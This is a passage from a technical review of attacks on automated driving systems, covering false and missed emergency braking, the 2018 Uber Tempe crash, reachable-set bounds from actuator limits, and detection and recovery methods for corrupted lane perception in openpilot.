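These tests cover familiar mistakes, such as braking for a strong radar echo from a metal plate. Neither involves a projected pedestrian or a sign on a billboard, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for either of these images.

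According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the rule's main requirements are that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. At 62 mph, a hard swerve takes less than half the distance of a full stop. The system therefore has to brake while a driver could still be planning to steer around the obstacle, and that driver may regard the braking as false.

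Carmakers challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025. In November 2026, the road-safety agency NHTSA proposed moving the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology has not progressed as much as expected. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026) opposes the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*.

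Most new American cars already have emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The delay therefore has less effect on whether cars have these systems than on how well the systems must work, including how well they must resist false alarms.

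In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the United States after a software update caused false collision warnings and emergency braking. Tesla traced the fault to a lost connection between two chips in the driving computer, which disrupted the neural networks that process video and made them produce wrong velocities for other vehicles. Nobody had attacked the cars, but the case shows that a wrong velocity can trigger emergency braking even when the other vehicle is real.

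In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. It had received 354 complaints in nine months of unexpected braking with driver assistance on, often at highway speed. At the time, the agency knew of no crashes or injuries from the problem. The complaints show that false braking happens outside laboratories, though they can't establish what the cars' perception systems detected.

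### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

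Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they restricted what the car could do in an emergency. The software defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

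If the hazard remained once the second had passed, the car braked up to the two caps, but only if that would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, and it did not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
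| 2.6 s | 45 mph | The laser scanner classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | She is partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | She is fully in its path, and the software begins suppressing braking |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

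Each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the object's history, including its true velocity, and had to start predicting the object's path again. As a result, it failed to predict that the woman would cross the car's path. A hijacked tracker fails differently, because it retains a false velocity.

The speeds in NTSB's timeline allow an estimate of how much the restrictions worsened the outcome. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The following estimates assume that braking starts at that moment instead, with everything else unchanged.

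| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated speed at the same point |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| At once, within Uber's caps of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| At once, reaching 7 m/s² in 0.3 s | 23 mph |
| At once, reaching 9 m/s² in 0.3 s | 11 mph |

Removing only the one-second delay would have made a small difference, because the jerk cap would still have kept the brakes from building force in time. The deceleration would have reached about 6 m/s² by the point of impact, so the 7 m/s² cap would never have applied. The jerk cap was the costlier of the two. (The last estimate is the least certain, since an error of a metre in the distance would change it by several miles per hour.)

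Gentler braking would have been enough if the software had recognised the danger earlier. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car had about 48 metres left and could have stopped in about 42 without exceeding Uber's caps. Strict braking limits are much more acceptable when perception gives plenty of warning.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

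The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, as she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed, and that the system's design of not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk. Uber later changed the software so that it braked as hard as permitted to lessen a collision and kept an object's history when its classification changed. The company also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

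### When the harm comes from not braking

An attacker who hid a pedestrian from a car's perception would create the same problem that occurred in Tempe without an attack. The car would keep driving, and a rate limit would not help because there would be no sudden steering or braking command to restrict.

A cap limits the harm from a false obstacle because it controls how far the brakes move. The harm from a hidden obstacle depends instead on how far the car travels before it reacts, which a cap doesn't control. A single corrupted frame that triggers cruise-control braking slows the car by about 0.01 m/s. If the car is travelling at 45 mph, a single frame that hides an obstacle adds a metre to its stopping distance, which in the worst case turns a near miss into a 10 mph impact.

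That worst case should be rare, because the car normally sees the obstacle in earlier frames and its tracker fills in a missing one. But if an attack hides the obstacle for a full second at the last possible moment, the car hits it at 43 mph instead of stopping. The ISO standard for cruise control also doesn't require the system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects.

Chen and colleagues tested a related attack in simulation, in which a patch on the back of a car makes openpilot overestimate the distance to that car by 10 to 38 metres and brake too late. They imitated the patch's effect by altering the neural network's output rather than using a printed patch. Without any safeguards, all 120 runs ended in an accident.

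| Safeguard | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% |
| The same driver, plus openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking | 45% |
| Emergency braking that uses the corrupted distance | 19% |
| Emergency braking with its own, uncorrupted sensor | 100% |

The limits added at most five percentage points, or six runs out of 120, which may be chance. Emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident because it acted when openpilot didn't. The same function prevented fewer than one in five accidents when it relied on the corrupted distance. The 100 percent figure depends on a sensor that never fails and that an attacker can't reach, so a real system would do worse.

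Emergency braking can also interfere with the driver's response. When Chen and colleagues combined this attack with one on steering, the driver prevented 69 percent of accidents without emergency braking but only about half with it. Emergency braking took priority over the driver, and braking often couldn't correct a steering error.

A rate limit can help when corrupted perception hides an obstacle the car is already braking for. Suppose a car is slowing at 9 m/s² when a corrupted frame makes the obstacle disappear. If the limit on brake release is 5 m/s³, the deceleration falls by just 0.25 m/s² before the next frame arrives. But the same limit prolongs false braking. If the car is braking at 9 m/s² for an obstacle that doesn't exist, the brakes take 1.8 seconds to release after it detects the error, and it loses another 8 m/s (18 mph) in that time.

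## Proving a bound on harm and detecting the attack in time

In some control systems, a limit on commands ensures that the system can't reach certain states, whatever the attacker does and however long the attack lasts. Control engineers prove this by studying the reachable set, which contains every state that commands within the limits can produce. If the set contains no dangerous state, no attack that works through those commands can do serious harm.

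### A bound for a single number

Suppose $x$ measures how far a system is from where it should be, and changes in each control cycle according to

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + u_k, \qquad |u_k| \le 0.2.$$

With no command, the error shrinks by 10 percent per cycle. An attacker who controls $u$ can add at most 0.2 per cycle. Starting from zero and pushing as hard as possible in one direction, the attacker gets $x$ to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.542. In general,

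$$x_k = 2\,(1 - 0.9^k),$$

which approaches 2 but never reaches it, because at 2 the natural shrinkage of 0.2 would cancel the push. The attacker can therefore never get $x$ outside the range from −2 to 2. If danger begins at 1.5, an engineer can lower the cap to 0.15 and the attacker will never get there.

The result depends on the factor of 0.9. If the factor were 1, the error would never shrink by itself and the pushes would add up. Any cap above zero would then let a patient attacker reach any value.

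### Enclosing the reachable set in an ellipsoid

Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, apply the same reasoning to systems with many states and commands:

$$x_{k+1} = F x_k + G u_k, \qquad [u_k]_i^2 \le \gamma_i.$$

Here $x$ is a list of quantities such as distances and speeds. The matrix $F$ describes how they change without commands, and $G$ describes how commands add to that change. Each $\gamma_i$ is the square of a magnitude limit. The paper doesn't cover rate limits.

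The exact reachable set is too hard to compute, so Kafash and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid. They look for a positive-definite matrix $P$ and a number $a$ between 0 and 1 such that $V(x) = x^T P x$ always satisfies

$$V(x_{k+1}) \le a\,V(x_k) + (1-a)\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{[u_k]_i^2}{\gamma_i}.$$

With $m$ commands, the sum is at most $m$. The value of $V$ starts at zero, and each new value is at most a weighted average of the old one and $m$, so $V$ never exceeds $m$. The system therefore stays inside the ellipsoid $x^T P x \le m$. Standard optimisation software can find the smallest such ellipsoid for a given $a$, and the researchers repeat the search for many values of $a$.

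In the one-number example, the best choice is $a = 0.9$, which gives $P = 0.25$. The ellipsoid is $0.25x^2 \le 1$, or $|x| \le 2$, which is the exact answer. Choosing $a = 0.95$ gives a bound of 2.33, which is true but looser. With more states, even the best ellipsoid usually contains some states the system can't reach, so the method may reject limits that are safe.

Engineers can also use the method to choose the limits. They mark the dangerous states, and the software searches for the loosest limits whose ellipsoid contains none of them. In a two-command example, the hardware limits were 2.83 and 3.16. Avoiding one dangerous region lowered them to 2.75 and 2.27, and avoiding a second lowered them to 1.33 and 0.87.

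Kafash and colleagues also simulated a platoon of three vehicles driving 1 metre apart at 60 km/h. Each vehicle kept its distance using its own sensors, and a second controller adjusted its acceleration based on wireless messages. With limits of about 1 m/s² on that adjustment, false messages caused a crash. The method lowered the limits to around 0.2 m/s², so that no sequence of false messages could cause a crash, but the platoon took longer to reach its intended speed. The guarantee also relies on the distance sensors, because the controllers that use them pull the vehicles back into position.

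### Adding a rate limit

To include a rate limit, an engineer can treat the last command as part of the state. Let $z_k = u_{k-1}$ be the last command and $d_k$ the change from it, with $|d_k| \le \Delta$. Then

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{k+1} \\ z_{k+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} F & G \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x_k \\ z_k \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} G \\ I \end{bmatrix} d_k.$$

This has the same form as before, with the change in the command as the new input. But the identity matrix $I$ in the lower row means the last command never shrinks by itself, so small changes can add up to an arbitrarily large command. A rate limit alone therefore gives no bound. The engineer also has to keep the magnitude limit or make the command decay a little in every cycle.

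In the one-number example with a magnitude limit of 0.2, an attacker needs 14 cycles to push $x$ past 1.5. Adding a rate limit of 0.05 per cycle raises this to 15 cycles, and a rate limit of 0.01 raises it to 25. In all three cases, the attacker can eventually push $x$ arbitrarily close to 2, so the rate limit delays the danger without preventing it.

A rate limit can protect more against attacks on a system that oscillates, because the most damaging attack pushes in time with the oscillation and the limit slows each reversal of the command.

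### Choosing actuators that an attacker can't misuse

In *DARIA*, Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues (2020) turned the method into a general design approach. Their simplest example is a valve that lets up to 470 litres of water per second into a tank. If an attacker could overflow the tank with this valve but not with one limited to 330 litres per second, installing the smaller valve makes the tank secure. Engineers can also enforce such limits in software, but an attacker might then find a way to change them.

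The attacker in this model can choose any command within the limits at any moment. Many earlier studies considered only particular attack patterns, such as adding a constant error or replaying old data, so their defences might fail against others.

Giraldo and colleagues first search for a sequence of commands that reaches a dangerous state. If they find one, the system is insecure, but it could still be insecure if they don't. They then compute the ellipsoid. If it contains no dangerous states, the system is secure. An overlap is inconclusive, because the system might not be able to reach that part of the ellipsoid. If neither step shows whether the system is secure, they tighten the limits until the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states.

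The first case study has four connected water tanks, each 20 centimetres high, and two pumps that run on 0 to 12 volts. With the full range available, two of the four attacks tested caused an overflow. The method restricted the pumps to within about 1.5 volts of their normal settings. None of the four attacks then caused an overflow, and a search over sequences of up to 5,000 steps found no other attack that did.

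The second case study is a platoon of four vehicles travelling 2 metres apart at 30 m/s. The attacker controls an extra acceleration signal in the first and last vehicles and tries to make the two middle ones collide.

| Limit on the extra acceleration | Lead vehicle brakes, last one accelerates | Attack found by computer search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Crash after 2 s | Not needed |
| 2.3 m/s² | No crash | Crash after 8 s |
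| 1.58 m/s² | No crash | No crash, and the ellipsoid rules one out |

With a limit of 2.3 m/s², the platoon survived the obvious attack but not one in which the last vehicle accelerated, braked and accelerated again, sending a growing wave through the platoon. Testing only the obvious attack would have made this limit look safe.

Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits can make a system slow to respond. They suggest tightening the limits only when a detector reports an attack or the system gets close to danger, though this would give the attacker another piece of logic to interfere with. Their proofs also assume a linear model, which describes most real systems only near their normal operating point.

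### Why a car in a lane has no such bound

A car's position in its lane behaves like the one-number example with a factor of 1, because nothing in the physics brings the car back to the middle of the lane. The lane-centering system normally does that, but when perception is corrupted, the system steers the car the wrong way.

Even a tiny constant steering error is therefore enough to take the car out of its lane. At 45 mph, a steering-wheel error of 0.1 degrees gives the RAV4 from the earlier calculations a lateral acceleration of 0.016 m/s², and the car reaches the highway lane line in just under 10 seconds. The magnitude limit would have to be below 0.003 degrees to keep the car in its lane for a minute, which is far too small for the car to follow a road.

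For the water tanks, the method always has a solution, because in the worst case an engineer can lock the pumps at their normal settings. The same fallback doesn't work for a car's steering, because a car locked straight ahead leaves its lane at the next bend.

Sharing the steering between a corrupted system and a healthy one may not help. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, studied an attacker who controls part of a command's range while a defender controls the rest. One of their examples is a double integrator, which has the same structure as a car's sideways motion. If the attacker has more than half of the range, no defence can keep the system within its bounds forever. With 70 percent, their formula guarantees at most four steps of safety in that example. A backup system that only adds a small correction to the steering would therefore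 fail to keep the car within its bounds if the corrupted system kept following a false lane, so giving the backup full control would be safer.

A steering limit can't keep a car in its lane indefinitely, but it provides some time for another system to act.

### The time budget in frames

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, define the time to hazard as the time from the start of an attack until the car reaches a hazardous state. They treat it as the maximum budget for noticing the problem and correcting it:

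$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{danger}}.$$

For the RAV4 at 45 mph under openpilot's steering limit, an uninterrupted attack reaches the highway lane line during the 21st frame. The best recovery stops the car's sideways motion in about 2.4 times the duration of the attack. If the attack is detected after 6 frames, recovery takes another 14.5. The total of 20.5 frames is just within the time an uninterrupted attack takes to reach the line.

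The condition is stricter than necessary because the car moves sideways more slowly during the recovery than it would if the attack continued. The table gives the actual result.

| Correction begins after | Frames until the sideways motion stops | Peak deviation | Meets the simple condition | Stays in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 10 | 3 cm | Yes | Yes |
| 6 frames | 20.5 | 21 cm | Yes | Yes |
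| 9 frames | 31 | 70 cm | No | Yes |
| 12 frames | 41 | 1.7 m | No | No |

The true budget is nine frames, or 0.45 seconds, which agrees with the earlier result that ten corrupted frames are enough to send the car over the line. This budget includes any delay in processing the images and switching controllers, so if those delays total two frames, the detector has seven.

Driving more slowly leaves more time to detect the attack. At 25 mph, the same steering limit allows 13 frames instead of 9. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) includes a related safeguard that slows the car when its perception becomes unstable, along with a limit on abrupt changes in braking. But the car has to slow down before the steering attack takes effect, because braking at 3.5 m/s² for 0.45 seconds reduces its speed by less than 4 mph.

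### Harmful commands inside the limits

Zhou and colleagues tested openpilot against a different threat, an attacker who has already broken into the car and can alter the commands themselves. In the main experiment, the altered commands always stayed within openpilot's limits, and the attack began when the car was already vulnerable, for example when it was close to the edge of its lane. Of 1,440 simulated runs, 83.4 percent led to a hazard and 44.5 percent to an accident, and openpilot raised an alert in only four.

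A limit on the size or speed of a command doesn't depend on the situation. Accelerating at 2 m/s² is normal on an empty road and dangerous close behind another car. The same steering movement can be harmless in the middle of a lane and cause a crash at its edge.

When the researchers allowed somewhat larger commands, the share of runs that led to a hazard fell to 76.6 percent, because the simulated driver noticed these commands and often braked in time. This result partly depends on how the driver was simulated. It treated a command as suspicious only if the command exceeded openpilot's limits or made the car drive more than 10 percent too fast. A real driver might also notice the car drifting towards a barrier.

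With commands inside the limits, steering attacks took about 1.4 seconds on average to cause a hazard, less than the 2.5 seconds the driver needed to react. Halving the permitted steering change didn't consistently slow the attacks. The average time rose from 1.1 to 1.3 seconds for attacks to the left, but fell from 1.6 to 1.4 for attacks to the right. Something other than the limit evidently affected these times. The simulated car drove poorly even without an attack, touching or crossing a lane line about once every two seconds. The panda's checks weren't running in the simulation, but they probably wouldn't have blocked these commands, because the researchers had designed the commands to pass them.

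### Detectors that compare the car with a model

A common way to detect attacks is to predict a car's motion and compare the prediction with its sensor readings. If the RAV4's steering wheel is at 10 degrees at 45 mph, the car should be turning at about 4.5 degrees per second. If the motion sensor shows no turn, something is wrong with the sensor, the steering or the speed reading. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, cites several systems that use such physical relationships, including SAVIOR.

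This comparison can't detect a false lane, because the car turns exactly as commanded. Detecting the error requires comparing the perceived lane with something else, such as a map and GPS, a second camera's view or the lane as it appeared a moment earlier.

Chen and colleagues used a detector that accumulates small differences over time. A reference model calculates a command from trustworthy sensor data. In each control cycle, the detector finds the difference $\delta$ between this command and openpilot's, subtracts an allowance $b$ for normal disagreement, and adds the result to a running total:

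$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\ S + \delta - b).$$

The detector raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.5 degrees at the steering wheel and the threshold is 10 degrees. If an attack turns the steering at openpilot's limit of 0.25 degrees per cycle while the reference stays at zero, the alarm comes in the 11th cycle, just over two frames after the attack begins. That leaves most of the budget for switching controllers.

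An attacker can avoid the alarm by keeping the steering command within 0.5 degrees of the reference controller's. If that controller doesn't know where the true lane is, a constant error of 0.5 degrees would take the car to the lane line in 4.3 seconds. A controller that knows the lane position increases its correction as the car drifts, so the attacker must also steer back towards the centre to stay undetected. If the controller turns the steering wheel by 5 degrees for each metre the car is off centre and damps the motion well, a lasting error of 0.5 degrees shifts the car by only about 10 centimetres.

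A detector with an independent view of the lane therefore makes a guarantee possible again. An undetected attack can push the car only slightly, while the controller keeps pulling it back, as in the example with the factor of 0.9. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) similarly combines actuator limits with a statistical detector to restrict a stealthy attacker.

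A trustworthy source, such as a map with GPS, might be too coarse for smooth steering but still good enough to reveal a false lane.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) detects attacks by running two networks on the same image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that outlines their shapes, and checking whether they disagree. In principle, this can expose an attack within a single frame, but it would miss an attack that fools both networks in the same way. *AD²* checks for consistency over space and time in end-to-end driving models, which often don't output the boxes or labels that other detectors need.

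*AdROD* (2026) addresses attacks that hide an object from the car. A printed pattern usually starts working only at a certain distance, so the object vanishes after the car has detected it. If the object stays missing for more than a set number of frames, the system switches on a more robust but more demanding group of detectors.

All these detectors also need a very low false-alarm rate, because a false alarm could make the car brake or hand control to the driver for no reason.

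### An early warning from the lane detector

Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *WIP*, simulated the road-patch attack and found that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached the patch. In one run, confidence dropped about 10 metres before the patch, before the car had started to deviate. At 20 m/s, a car covers 10 metres in half a second, or ten frames, so this warning could double the time available.

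openpilot's usual response to low confidence, relying more on the predicted path, made matters worse, because the patch had also bent that path to the left.

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, by the same group, uses the drop in confidence to switch to a more cautious mode. The system runs its network 20 times on each image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the outputs vary. It combines this variation with the network's estimate of its error to get an uncertainty for each point on the lane lines. It then widens the range of possible positions for each line and gives more weight to the less uncertain line when planning the path.

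The system also stores its perception results from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds. When confidence is low, it uses the most confident result among them. If the car is going too fast, it brakes as well.

Jiao and colleagues first tested this on images of a straight highway at 20 m/s. The attack moved the original openpilot more than 1.5 metres to the side, and the new system reduced this deviation by about 67 percent. In a simulator, where the images changed with the car's movement, the deviation fell from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres. A highway car with a margin of 0.735 metres would have stayed in its lane in all the simulator tests.

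It is encouraging that the system reduced the harm without knowing the true position of the lane. However, the patch was designed to attack the original openpilot. An attacker who designed one against the new system might find a pattern that bends the lane lines while keeping the confidence high. The stored frames help only briefly, because none is clean after seven corrupted frames in a row. If low confidence makes the car brake, an attacker can also cause needless braking with any pattern that lowers the network's confidence.

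### Steering the car back

The 2024 survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* defines recovery as bringing the physical system back to an acceptable state. By this definition, a car has recovered only when it is back in its lane, even if its camera images return to normal sooner. Something has to steer it there, possibly while the camera still shows a false lane.

A car can drive for a short time using information from before the attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that detects false GPS altitudes by comparing them with its control actions, then replaces them with altitudes predicted by a physical model. A car could similarly store the last trustworthy lane and estimate its own position from wheel speeds and motion sensors. At 45 mph, an error of half a degree in the heading estimate would take the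 car to the lane line in about 4 seconds. Driving over a 36-metre patch takes only 1.8 seconds, so the stored lane could be enough to get the car past it, as long as that lane was recorded before the patch affected the camera.

A vehicle can still recover poorly from an attack even with correct sensor data. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on normal driving to take over whenever their accumulating detector raised an alarm, and gave it uncorrupted data. Against attacks that falsified the road's curvature, the network prevented 40 percent of accidents. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48 percent, and one who reacted after 1 second prevented 77.5 percent. When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, the network prevented nearly all forward collisions but drove out of its lane in 66 percent of runs. It was a basic model built for comparison, so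 a more capable one might do much better.

Detectors also miss attacks and raise false alarms, so a recovery system must allow for their errors. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents LASE-AD, which uses the pattern of alerts to estimate which sensors are under attack. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, it did substantially better than existing methods, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. The researchers have yet to test it on a ground vehicle.

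An attacker may also strike again before the car has recovered. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes a controller that switches to a safe mode for a fixed time whenever a detector reports an attack. Its guarantee covers repeated attacks only if the system has enough time between them to return to a safer region. In a temperature-control example, *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows that the system survived repeated attacks when its parts recovered quickly, but the temperature fell below the safe minimum when one part took too long.

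For the RAV4 at 45 mph, a 9-frame attack leaves the car 70 centimetres off its path, about 4 centimetres short of the line. If a second attack began with the car in that position and driving straight, the budget would be only 3 frames.
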